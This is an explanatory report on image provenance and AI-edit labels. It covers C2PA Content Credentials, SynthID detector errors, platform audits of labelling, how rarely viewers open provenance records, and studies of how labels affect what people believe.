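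Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said the images were not AI-made or AI-edited. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Such a result may be a false positive, in which the detector mistakes ordinary image patterns for a watermark. Or the file may contain a real watermark from a minor edit that the person posting the picture did not know about or did not consider AI. The detector would then be right about the file, and the politician could still be honest. It is unclear which of these Google found, or what it changed. The update suggests a fault in the detector, but Full Fact calls the images only "apparently real", and a politician's denial cannot rule out that a member of staff used an AI tool earlier.

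The photographer Berg (2026) had already complained to Google in February 2026 that the detector marked authentic raw photos as "Generated with Google AI" after processing with masking tools, such as those in Adobe Lightroom Classic. Masking lets a photographer adjust one part of a picture separately. Berg warned that people would trust quick snapshots but distrust carefully edited journalism. This single complaint does not establish how common the problem was.

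Other errors may come from the chatbot that relays the result. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Google's Gemini contradicted its earlier SynthID result for the same video, and suggests that Gemini mixes up results within a chat. Novak tested a wholly generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. Gemini correctly identified AI involvement but got its extent badly wrong, answering that Grimace had been added to a real photo of the two men.

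Even a correct result of "made or edited" doesn't show how much of the image AI produced. It could apply to a photo of a real street with one passer-by removed or to a picture of a street that never existed.

### Three rules for drawing the line

A label could apply to any use of AI, to any newly generated pixels, or to any edit that changes what appears to have happened. The table applies these rules to some difficult cases.

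| Case | Any use of AI | Newly generated pixels | Change to the event shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model removes noise in the camera | Label | No label | No label |
| The owner removes dust with Generative Fill | Label | Label | No label |
| The owner removes the same dust with the Clone Stamp | No label | No label | No label |
| The owner crops one person out of an argument | No label | No label | Label |
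| The owner pastes in a person from another photo by hand | No label | No label | Label |
| Magic Eraser removes a passer-by | Label | Label | Depends on what the photo is meant to show |

A rule based on any use of AI would label most photos from a phone that uses learned noise reduction. If nearly all genuine photos and nearly all fakes have the label, it barely helps viewers tell them apart. The rule would also miss forgeries made by hand.

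Google's wording is close to the rule about newly generated pixels. That rule excludes ordinary noise reduction and covers the removed passer-by, the added friend and the new beach. But it treats removing a speck of dust the same as removing a person, and it misses any deception that uses only recorded pixels. For example, software could combine one person's smile from the first frame of a burst with another person's glance from the fifth. The camera recorded every part of the result, but the two people never looked like that at the same moment.

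A minimum size for the generated area would exempt dust removal, but it could also exempt small edits that matter. The region marked in C2PA's tree-removal example would fill only about 1.3% of a 12-megapixel photo, and changing a facial expression may need less. The Intercept (2026) examined a picture that the White House had posted on X, a real photo altered to show an activist crying. Adding tears can change what a viewer believes about an arrest or a protest while altering very few pixels. Google's detector was unreliable on this picture. Its first result indicated that someone had manipulated the picture with Google's AI, and its third was that Google's AI had not made it.

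The rule about the event shown comes closest to what someone using a photo as evidence wants to know. Under this rule, the dust edit doesn't count, but the tears, the crop and the person pasted in by hand do. People will disagree about how to apply it, though. Erasing a passer-by from a holiday photo probably doesn't matter in an album, but if the police later want to know who was in the street that evening, the same edit, which the owner may have made months earlier, removes a possible witness.

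Software can apply the first two rules without analyzing the picture. A developer decides once whether a tool uses AI and whether it generates new pixels, and the program writes the matching code each time someone uses that tool. IPTC designed its vocabulary for this purpose. It says its codes describe how a file was made, not the intent behind it, and it deliberately left out a code for "deepfake".

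To apply the rule about events, software would have to compare the two versions and judge whether the changes mattered. An AI model may be able to spot the changes, for example that a person has disappeared. But whether they matter depends on information outside the file, such as a caption added a week later, so the same edited photo could be harmless in one post and misleading in another. Legislators face a similar problem with the EU's exemption for AI that assists with standard editing, because somebody has to decide which edits are standard.

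A device can still help people judge this themselves, for example by providing a manifest that marks the altered region or a reference image that still shows the passer-by.

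## What happens to the record when a photo is posted or sent?

A marked region or an edit history helps viewers only if it reaches them along with the picture. Most photos travel through a social network or a messaging app, and the company that runs it can do four separate things with a Content Credential:

- keep the record in the copy that other people download
- read the record when the photo arrives
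- show a label based on the record
- let viewers open the record and look through the history

A company may keep a photo's record, read it or show users a label, without doing all three. An email attachment usually keeps its record because the mail service passes on the file unchanged, but the service doesn't read the record or show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

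A platform can also read the record, show a label and then discard the record. Suppose the owner of a Pixel 10 erases the passer-by and posts the street photo on such a platform. Followers can see that the photo was edited with AI. But if one of them saves the photo and posts it elsewhere, the second platform receives a file without the record.

### Why platforms strip files

A phone photo often measures about 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. A platform that shrinks it to 1,080 by 810 keeps about 7% of the pixels and then compresses the image again. Resizing software often writes a new file that contains only the picture, and *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) warns that platforms may lose the provenance record when they re-encode uploads this way. Copying the old manifest into the new file wouldn't restore a valid record, because the manifest's hash wouldn't match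 the new image.

A platform could instead sign a new manifest that lists the resizing, as an editing app does for an edit. This takes more work than discarding the metadata, since the platform has to check every upload and protect a signing key.

Metadata also takes up space. If, for illustration, a record took 20 kilobytes and a platform sent a billion small previews a day, attaching the record to each would add 20 terabytes of daily traffic. But the platform could keep one copy of the record on its servers and send it only when a viewer asked. File size is therefore a good reason to leave the record out of previews, but a weak reason to delete it.

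Privacy is a stronger reason to remove information. The GPS coordinates in a photo taken at home can reveal where its owner lives, so a platform may want to delete them from everything people post. It can do this without losing the credential, but the method depends on where the phone stored the coordinates.

If the coordinates are in the ordinary metadata, the platform can delete them without removing the credential, because a JPEG stores the two in different segments. But if the phone's hash covers the deleted bytes, the file no longer matches the hash, and the platform has to sign a new manifest. If the coordinates are in an assertion inside the phone's manifest, the platform may be able to redact the assertion and declare that it did so.

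The platform could also replace the whole chain with a single new manifest, recording that it received a valid camera capture with one AI edit. This reveals the least about the owner, but viewers have to trust the platform's account of what the phone recorded.

The credential can be a privacy risk even without a location. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human-rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to investigative reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and required her name, email address and country at installation. A record signed by the software could lead back to her, even though she used no AI. Google avoids part of this problem on the Pixel 10 by using a new key for each photo, but other makers' tools may not. A platform that strips the whole record protects people whichever tool they used.

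Even a publisher that keeps a photo's record can lose it when its website delivers the photo. Many websites use a content delivery service, which stores copies of pictures close to readers and often resizes them for each screen. To preserve the record, the service would have to sign a new manifest for each resized copy, as a social platform would.

### What happened to AI files on social platforms

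Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They confirmed that the file had a Content Credential, which named OpenAI as the issuer and disclosed the use of generative AI. They then posted the video to eight platforms with the default post settings.

All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. Because YouTube had removed the record, no one else could use it to check the notice.

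The test used a single video, so it can't provide an error rate for any platform. Not every platform had promised to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to do so, while Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images. Snapchat appeared to have no connection with the standard, and X had left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter. A Google spokesperson, Christa Muldoon, told the Post that adoption would take time and the work was continuing. LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond.

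Indicator ran a larger test of labels that month, publishing 516 posts containing AI images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for AI images, at 55%. Among AI videos, TikTok labelled only those made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators.

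Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute these findings. They declined to comment on the record but said in background conversations that labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not reply. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that disclosure was not the platforms' highest priority.

For its second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The last column of the table comes from IPTC's analysis of the results. IPTC's codes can appear inside a C2PA manifest or in an ordinary metadata field.

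| Platform | AI files labelled, March 2026 | What the platform seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records from Google and OpenAI, but not the ordinary IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA records and the IPTC field, but not Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About half | OpenAI's C2PA records, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | The IPTC field, but not C2PA records |

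Indicator does not appear to have repeated the platform audit by September 2026. In August, it published a related test of the detectors that AI companies offer for their own output. It found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled five of the six.

TikTok's own figures are much larger but harder to interpret. The company has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). That total combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own disclosures, so it does not show how many labels came from reading Content Credentials. It also does not show how many AI items TikTok missed.

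### Why the same picture gets a label on one platform only

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but missed files from different companies. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised files from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. If Indicator tested roughly equal numbers of files from each company, recognising the files from two of the three would give a score of about 67%.

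The scores therefore depend heavily on which generators Indicator chose. LinkedIn labelled every OpenAI file correctly but none of the files made with Meta's tools. Pinterest and YouTube also labelled every OpenAI file correctly, so all three platforms would have received perfect scores if the audit had used only OpenAI's tools.

LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not seem to read the ordinary IPTC field, which Meta AI uses. Google and OpenAI both write C2PA manifests, but they use different versions of the specification. Pinterest's software could interpret OpenAI's simpler manifests but not the more complex assertions in Google's. A generator can therefore follow the standard and still produce a record that a platform claiming to support C2PA cannot interpret.

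Format does not explain all of Instagram's misses. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta AI, Instagram labelled fewer than half of those, even though it seemed to read the field that Meta AI uses. The format explanation also conflicts with PetaPixel's 2024 tests, in which Instagram labelled a photo after Photoshop's Generative Fill had written C2PA data into it. Either Instagram changed its software between the two tests, or those Photoshop files contained some other signal that it could read. IPTC used the labels that appeared, not the platforms' code, to infer what each platform reads.

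Indicator found that the result also depended on the device used for the upload, so the same app could behave differently on an iPhone, an Android phone and a computer. An app may compress a picture on the phone before sending it, which removes the record before the platform's servers can read it.

IPTC recommends that generators write the code in both places, so that more platforms will find it. This would probably raise the scores quickly. But the ordinary field has no signature, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that anyone can easily change such metadata. Someone could, for example, add an AI code to a genuine photo to make it look fake.

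Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately and lack only the will. Indicator's results partly support him. LinkedIn recognised all the files from two different generators, which suggests that a large platform can read these records. Keeping a record valid when a photo is resized is harder, and Indicator's scores do not show whether any platform can do it, because they measure labels.

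### Camera photos remain largely untested

The Post and Indicator both used AI-generated files. No published audit seems to have followed camera-signed photos, or photos edited with a phone's AI tools, through the main platforms and messaging apps. PetaPixel's Instagram tests come closest because they included edited photos of real scenes, but they covered only one platform and only edits made in Adobe's programs.

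The 67% figure therefore doesn't show how often LinkedIn would correctly label a Pixel photo with a passer-by erased. A platform might recognise the code for wholly generated pictures but ignore the one for edited photos, or choose not to label edits. It might also ignore records of ordinary captures because its software was built to find AI.

The audits also can't show how often platforms label genuine photos as AI. Every file that Indicator posted came from an AI tool, so a platform that labelled every upload as AI would have scored 100%. A useful audit would also include untouched photos from a Pixel 10, lightly edited photos and photos with no record, and would check the downloaded copies as well as the labels.

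A platform that discards AI records from videos would probably discard capture records from them too, because software that drops unfamiliar metadata usually does so whatever the metadata contains. But platforms often process photos and videos separately, so the Post's result is weaker evidence about photos.

Photos from newer phones carry information that platforms could read. According to IPTC, the Pixel 10 adds a digital source type, `computationalCapture`, to every picture from its camera. A platform that looked for this code in a valid manifest could show that a photo began as a camera capture. If it also read the codes for later edits, it could show that the owner had used AI.

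Some of Google's apps use a different format, however. Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) found that Pixel Studio, Google's image-making app, used only the ordinary IPTC field. If platforms still worked as they did in Indicator's March audit, Instagram might label a Pixel Studio picture but miss an AI edit from Google Photos on the same phone, while LinkedIn might do the reverse.

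Android Authority also showed that deleting a photo's credential can hide the use of AI from checkers. Its reporter took a photo at 100x zoom on a Pixel 10 Pro, which uses generative AI at that magnification, so the phone marked the photo "Edited with AI tools". The reporter then deleted the credential with a free program. The date, time and camera details remained, but neither Google Photos nor C2PA's checking site found any sign of AI. When the reporter instead moved a credential from one picture to another, both checkers detected the mismatch.

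The reporter suggests treating a photo as suspicious if its metadata lists a Pixel 10 but it has no capture record. This could work for a file that comes straight from the phone, but it is much less reliable for a photo from the internet. If a platform deletes the capture record but keeps the camera details, a genuine photo will look just as suspicious. Somebody could also have typed "Pixel 10" into the metadata of a photo from another camera.

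### Showing that a camera took it

YouTube launched a "Captured with a camera" notice in October 2024 (PetaPixel, *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future*, 2024). It appears in a video's expanded description, under "How this content was made". To get the notice, a creator has to film with a tool that supports version 2.1 or later of the C2PA specification and keep the record intact until the upload.

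YouTube shows its notice only if nobody has edited the sound or picture, although its help page also advises creators to avoid "significant alterations". It is unclear whether trimming a few seconds from the end would disqualify a video. Even saving the file to a photo album that does not support the right version may break the record. YouTube tells viewers that a missing notice does not mean anyone altered the video.

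The notice also shows who signed the record, in a line beginning "Info from". Viewers can therefore distinguish a camera maker's statement from one by YouTube, though they still rely on YouTube to relay it correctly. YouTube acknowledges that a creator could film a screen showing a synthetic video and get a valid capture record. It expects camera makers to develop ways to detect this, as Sony has tried to do by checking that the subject is three-dimensional.

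YouTube also uses Content Credentials for AI disclosures. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators cannot adjust the disclosure on content containing C2PA metadata. This prevents them from switching off an accurate AI notice, but it also prevents them from correcting the notice in YouTube's settings if an editing program has written the wrong code. Anyone who deletes the metadata before uploading avoids the restriction.

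Google Messages has made the clearest progress with photos sent privately. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reported on 2 September that the app could display Content Credentials for photos, videos and audio. If a friend sends the street photo with the passer-by erased, the recipient can press and hold the message, tap "Info" and scroll down to "How this was made", which gives much the same information as Google Photos.

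This works only in the Google Messages Android app, not in the web version. The record must also still be attached when the photo arrives, so if another app removed it before the friend sent the photo, Messages shows no "How this was made" section.

Because Google Messages supports Content Credentials, a Pixel owner can now take, edit and send a photo using only Google apps that handle them. There seem to be no similar tests of WhatsApp, Signal or Apple's Messages, so it is unclear how often the record survives when a photo is sent through those apps.

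### Meta's response to its critics

Meta had the weakest result in Indicator's second audit, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* reported that Meta could add its "AI info" label automatically only to still images, by reading their metadata. For video and audio, it relied on users to disclose AI use or on its policy staff to step in.

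The case concerned a fake video of destroyed buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, which a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted in June 2025. It received more than 700,000 views. Six people reported it, but neither Meta's staff nor a fact-checker reviewed it. The Board pointed out that someone already pretending to run a news outlet would not disclose the use of AI.

The Board acknowledged that some generators attach no metadata and that people can easily remove it before posting. It still wanted Meta to attach Content Credentials to everything its AI tools create, and to make credentials "clearly and consistently visible and accessible" whenever they are available. Meta would then have to let people inspect the record as well as read a short label.

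Meta first said it would make the changes when this was "technically and operationally possible", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta told by Oversight Board better moderation is needed for AI-generated deepfakes* (2026). It responded formally on 8 May. Mansour, who co-chairs the Board, reports in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta refused to create a separate set of rules for AI content. Meta counted three of the seven recommendations as partly implemented. It was exploring stronger credentials, watermarks and detection tools, and considering whether to publish clear penalties for people who fail to disclose AI use. Mansour noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years.

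On 2 December 2026, Meta announced new penalties for people who post realistic AI-generated images, video or audio on Instagram or Facebook without a label. The earlier disclosure rule left out images. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Meta will limit the reach of unlabeled posts it catches and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. People can restore a post's eligibility by adding a label or asking for a review. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", as quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*.

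Minimally edited images are exempt, which should protect a photographer who removed a speck of dust. It is less clear whether erasing a passer-by counts as minimal. Enforcement also depends on detection. If Meta continues to rely on metadata, the new penalties could discourage people from keeping it, because they might avoid losing reach by deleting an accurate AI record from the file.

Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* had already criticised automatic labelling for depending on a signal that "the trustworthy attach and the untrustworthy remove". A label for genuine captures would reverse the incentive to remove the record, because an owner would need the record to get the label. Instagram may already offer one. AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026), an article on a news-summary site, describes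 a "Captured with a camera" label on Instagram for verified camera content, including content with minor edits. If that is accurate, Instagram must be reading some form of capture record, and owners of phones that sign every photo would have a reason to keep it.

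## Will ordinary viewers check?

A label or record helps only if somebody looks at it. A viewer can understand what "Edited with AI tools" means and still never open the panel that contains those words.

No phone maker or platform appears to publish how often people open Content Credentials. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the steps each app requires, Google's count of checks made with its own detector, and years of research on security indicators in web browsers.

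### Steps to reach the record

The table counts actions from the moment the picture is on the viewer's screen.

| Where the viewer sees the picture | What the viewer has to do | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, if the post has a Content Credentials icon | Select the icon | 1 |
| Facebook or Instagram, if the post has an "AI info" label | Select the label | 1 |
| Google Photos app | Tap "More", tap "About", scroll to "How this was made" | 3 |
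| Google Messages on Android | Press and hold the message, tap "Info", scroll to "How this was made" | 3 |
| A web verifier, such as C2PA's Verify site | Save the picture, open the site, upload the file | At least 3 |
| Gemini | Save the picture, open Gemini, upload the file, type a question | 4, plus signing in |

At best, a viewer on a social network can check a picture with a single tap. *Media Integrity and Authentication* shows how five platforms displayed the same picture, which was made with Microsoft Designer in February 2026 and carried a Content Credential. LinkedIn added its icon automatically. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed a notice after the poster chose to disclose the use of AI, so viewers there relied on the poster's honesty to have anything to tap.

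LinkedIn's icon also shows viewers that a record exists. Google's instructions for Google Photos and Sood's for Google Messages mention no such sign on the picture itself. If a friend sends the street photo with the passer-by erased, the recipient has to decide to check an ordinary-looking photo before finding out whether it has any history to read.

Viewers have to leave the app to use a web verifier, and if they save the picture as a screenshot, they lose its Content Credential. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that Gemini checks for both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks, so Gemini might still detect a Google AI edit in a screenshot.

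### What makes a viewer suspicious

Without an icon, viewers usually need something in the picture or its context to prompt them to check. The picture is becoming less useful for this. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identified images from early versions of the Midjourney generator about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A real photo with one person removed probably offers even fewer clues, because most of the image is real.

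Many people also overestimate their ability to spot AI-generated photos. In a consumer survey by Clutch (2025), which publishes reviews of business services, 66% of respondents felt confident that they could, but 57% were wrong when tested. People who trust their own judgement have little reason to open a panel.

PsyPost's *Cognitive psychologist explains why AI images fool so many people* attributes many missed fakes to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice even obvious things while concentrating on something else. People scrolling through a feed are usually following friends or news, not inspecting the details of each picture. Emotion may make this worse. Setionago's (2026) *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* reports on research suggesting that people may react to emotionally charged AI images before asking whether they are real.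 If so, the pictures that spread fastest could be among the least likely to be checked.

Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, published an experiment on 21 August 2026 that is relevant to whether viewers become suspicious without prompting. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an article written by AI, describes the design. The researcher, Rachel Banawa, showed 77 US adults six versions of a consulting firm's homepage for ten seconds each. The versions differed only in the main photo. Three photos came from ChatGPT and three from a stock library. Nobody told the participants which was which.

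Participants could rate and comment on each page, but commenting on AI was "not a top priority for the vast majority of participants". Those who suspected AI gave the site lower ratings, even when the photo was real. One participant dismissed a photo of real people as "fake/AI generated". A capture record could have corrected that mistake, but a system that records only AI edits would have had no record to show.

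The experiment doesn't show how often viewers suspect AI, because Pipeline Mag found no count of the participants who did and no significance test for the lower ratings. People also have little reason to care whether a photo on a consulting firm's homepage is real. A news photo from a war might raise more doubts, and it might also provoke the quick emotional response that Setionago describes.

Checking every picture would take a lot of time in any case. Someone who saw 300 pictures a day and spent 15 seconds on each would need 75 minutes. Russell (2026), in *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, treats misinformation as a systemic problem for this reason, and points to research on the limits and drawbacks of relying on each person to be constantly sceptical.

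### Counts of actual checks

In the largest published count of checks, Google DeepMind announced on X that people had used SynthID watermark verification in Gemini more than 50 million times. Google had already watermarked over 20 billion pieces of AI-generated content when it launched that feature, according to its *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. These figures give about one check for every 400 watermarked items.

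The share of watermarked items that anyone checked in Gemini is probably smaller, because Google has kept adding watermarks since the launch, several people may check the same picture, and many of the pictures they upload will have no SynthID watermark. The share of *viewings* that lead to a check must be smaller still, since one picture can have thousands of viewers. The number of checks looks less negligible relative to the number of users. If Gemini had 500 million users, a round number used for illustration, 50 million checks would be one for every ten users over the whole period.

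Google DeepMind is now extending the check to Google Search and the Chrome browser, where people can ask "Is this made with AI?" They may no longer have to save and upload a file, but they still have to think of asking. There seem to be no comparable counts for Search, Chrome or C2PA's Verify site. Meta's figure of 330 million is the number of items users saw with an "AI info" label, not the number of times anyone tapped the label.

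Studies that log clicks on a picture's history are just as scarce. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) tested a prototype social feed that attaches a credit history to images, using pictures connected with the Iran-US war. The software logged how often 15 viewers opened the histories and for how long. But the viewers had three minutes and a checklist that prompted them to open a history, so the logs can't show how many would have opened one unprompted.

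Eye-tracking research has a similar gap. *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* (2025) tracked the eye movements of 255 people as they tried to pick the generated image from each pair of images of cars or buildings. This can show where people look in a picture when they already know that one of the two is fake, but not whether they look at a small icon beside it.

Surveys of attitudes can't tell us whether ordinary viewers will check. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, a review concerned with written content, notes that most of the research it covers asked people to rate trust, authenticity or quality after seeing a disclosure. Such studies show participants the disclosure, so participants don't have to look for it.

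### The padlock and the company name

Web browsers provide a much longer record of whether people notice signs of authenticity. For years, most browsers showed two such signs in the address bar. A padlock meant the connection was encrypted and a certificate matched the site's address. Some companies also paid extra and went through days or weeks of vetting to get an extended-validation certificate. For those companies' sites, the browser displayed the company's legal name and country beside the address, partly so visitors could notice when an impostor's site lacked them.

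Kelley and Bertenthal (2015), in *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web*, separated what people say about such signs from what they do. They began by noting that most users are unaware of the information and that some who know about it ignore it.

In a later Google study, *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid the company name from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard release for two weeks in January 2019 and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations. Both groups visited the same genuine sites and saw the padlock. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have hesitated, for example by leaving sooner or withholding their card details.

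| Behaviour on sites with a company-name certificate | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Form submissions, as a share of page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Suggested card details accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits on which the user opened the site-information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. That panel is the nearest equivalent to "How this was made", because it opens when a user clicks the sign in the address bar. People opened it about once in 400 page visits when the name was displayed and about once in 5,000 when it wasn't. Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether the name made people curious or gave them a larger target to click by accident. The group that saw the name opened the certificate only about once in 45,000 page visits (0.0022%).

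The same team ran surveys in which participants saw a login page for PayPal in the United States or HSBC in the United Kingdom. For some participants, the address bar showed the company's country as Mexico, Russia or Brazil. This made no significant difference to how comfortable participants felt about logging in, and no more than 8% in any group remarked on the odd country. At most 2% gave the company-name certificate as a reason for feeling comfortable.

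More participants mentioned the padlock or another sign of encryption, between 16% and 35% in each group. But anyone who controls a web address, including a scammer, can get an ordinary certificate cheaply, so those participants were reassured by a sign that doesn't show whether a site is trustworthy.

Browser makers had several reasons to make the company name less prominent. It did not measurably protect users, and it could confuse those who read it. Visitors to the personal finance site Mint, for example, saw the name of its owner, "Intuit Inc." Researchers had also obtained certificates in misleading names. Apple's Safari had already dropped the company name by the time of the study. Chrome moved it out of the address bar later in 2019 and replaced the padlock with a neutral icon in 2023.

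Encryption had also become normal, so marking a site as secure did little to distinguish it from others. Slides for the talk by Thompson and colleagues show the word "Secure" disappearing from Chrome first, then the padlock at some future date, leaving only the address. Thompson and colleagues compare two dashboard lights, "check engine" and "engine OK". Drivers need the first, but the second would be on nearly all the time, and few drivers would notice if it went out.

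### Where photos differ from websites

A browser can block pages with an invalid certificate without blocking many legitimate sites, because nearly all of them have a valid one. Photo apps can't do the same with photos that lack a Content Credential. Most genuine photos don't have one, so the app would block most of the user's own album.

Other differences suggest that photo records will attract even less attention than the company name did. The name was always visible, whereas "How this was made" takes three actions to reach. Visitors to a bank's website were also about to type in a password, and had more to lose than somebody scrolling past a street photo. The panel in Google Photos also relies on a company name, with "Info by Google LLC" or another signer above each part of the history. Chrome's users showed little interest in that kind of detail.

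The browser results are weaker evidence about labels for AI edits. Thompson and colleagues removed a reassuring sign from genuine sites and tested whether people noticed its absence. "Media captured with a camera" is a similar reassuring sign, but "Edited with AI tools" is more like the "check engine" light because it indicates a particular change. Viewers may notice it more readily, provided nobody has removed it.

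An average over all page visits also obscures the rare cases when someone has a strong reason to check. A person about to buy a used car from a photo might gladly tap three times to see the photo's history. For that buyer, having a surviving record from the seller's phone matters more than the fact that most people never open one.

### Letting software do the checking

An app could read the record of every picture it displays and show a warning automatically. LinkedIn already does part of this by displaying an icon automatically. Google Docs does something similar for writing. Nielsen Norman Group shows a document to which Google Docs had added the notice "This section resembles AI text." With automatic checking, viewers don't have to be suspicious, know where the panel is or tap to open it.

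It doesn't guarantee that anyone notices the result. People overlooked the company name even though it was in plain view. Thompson and colleagues instead recommend active, negative signs, such as a full-page warning that interrupts the user. An app would need a reliable trigger to show such a warning for photos, and each candidate has a problem. Software can easily detect a recorded AI edit, but most such edits are harmless, and the dishonest ones may have no record. A hash check can fail because someone innocently cropped the photo in an old program.

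At present, warning viewers about every missing record would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 photos are deceptive and have no capture record, and that 2% of the other 990 have one. An app would show about 980 warnings, of which 10 would be right, and people would soon learn to dismiss them. If 95% of the other photos had records, the app would show only about 60 warnings, and one in six would be right. Signing photos by default could make automatic warnings far more useful, even if hardly anyone opened a record by hand, but only if most cameras did this and most platforms kept the records.

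Another reply is that one viewer who checks can alert everyone else. This is more plausible for pictures with a large audience. If one viewer in 10,000 checked, a photo with 100,000 viewers would have ten checkers on average, and almost certainly at least one. But they would all be examining much the same file, so if the platform had deleted the record, none of them would find it.

The alert must then reach the other viewers. For example, six people reported the fake video of Haifa to Meta, but nobody reviewed it. In a private group chat, a warning could reach everyone in seconds, but people would rarely check. At the same rate of one in 10,000, somebody in a chat of ten people would check about one photo in every thousand.

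## What do viewers conclude from a label, or from its absence?

A viewer who opens a photo's history or notices its label still has to decide what to conclude about the picture. Researchers study this by showing people histories or labels and asking what they believe. Participants must judge each post, so the effects are probably larger than they would be among people scrolling through a feed.

### Honest photos with a broken record

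*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the few tests of C2PA-style records, run before Google's and Samsung's phones wrote them. The researchers showed a mock Twitter feed to 595 people in the US and UK. Participants rated seven images and two videos without records, then rated them again with an icon that opened a short history of each item. Both times, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it.

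The records helped people recognise fakes. Each participant saw two deceptive composites made from parts of different pictures. Once people could see the records, trust in the composites fell by about 0.7 points and agreement with their false claims fell by almost 0.9 points.

About half of the participants saw a feed in which some records had faults. An "incomplete" record was missing an edit, and an "invalid" one represented tampering.

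| Record shown | Change in trust, items with a true claim | Change in trust, items with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because different items had different kinds of record. But Feng and colleagues also showed the same genuine news picture to some participants with a normal record and to others with an invalid one. The invalid record reduced trust by a further 1.13 points, more than a quarter of the scale. For another news picture, an incomplete record reduced trust by a further 0.48 points.

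Many participants seem to have mistaken a fault in the record for a fault in the picture. One liked that the icon changed colour because it indicated "there could be a problem with the image", although the colour applied only to the record. Participants still rated their own understanding of the icons and panels at 4.11 out of 5. Nobody had explained the two kinds of fault to them, and most people using a real app would get no explanation either.

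This misreading would hurt honest photographers, because an innocent crop can also break a record, and a viewer who reacted like these participants would then trust a genuine photo much less. Someone who wanted to discredit a photo could also damage its record on purpose. An app could instead display a message that the file has changed since signing and that nobody can tell how, but Feng and colleagues did not test such a message.

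### Does "AI-generated" mean "false"?

"AI-generated" describes how somebody made a picture, not whether its message is true. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether viewers make this distinction. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had a label in a small banner below the image. After a short distracting task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim. The first experiment, in October 2023, used 3,223 Americans and 14 images. The second, that December, used 4,356 Americans and 29 images.

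| What the banner told viewers | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| AI generated the media | First | −0.14 |
| Somebody altered, manipulated or fabricated the media | First | −0.27 |
| "False", with a reference to fact-checkers | First | −0.23 |
| AI generated the image, and it could mislead people | Second | −0.34 |
| Somebody edited or digitally altered the image, and it could mislead people | Second | −0.28 |

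A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A drop of 0.14 standard deviations would move a typical viewer from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile, and the "False" label would move the same viewer to about the 41st. The label that neutrally described the process therefore had much of the effect of the "False" label, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

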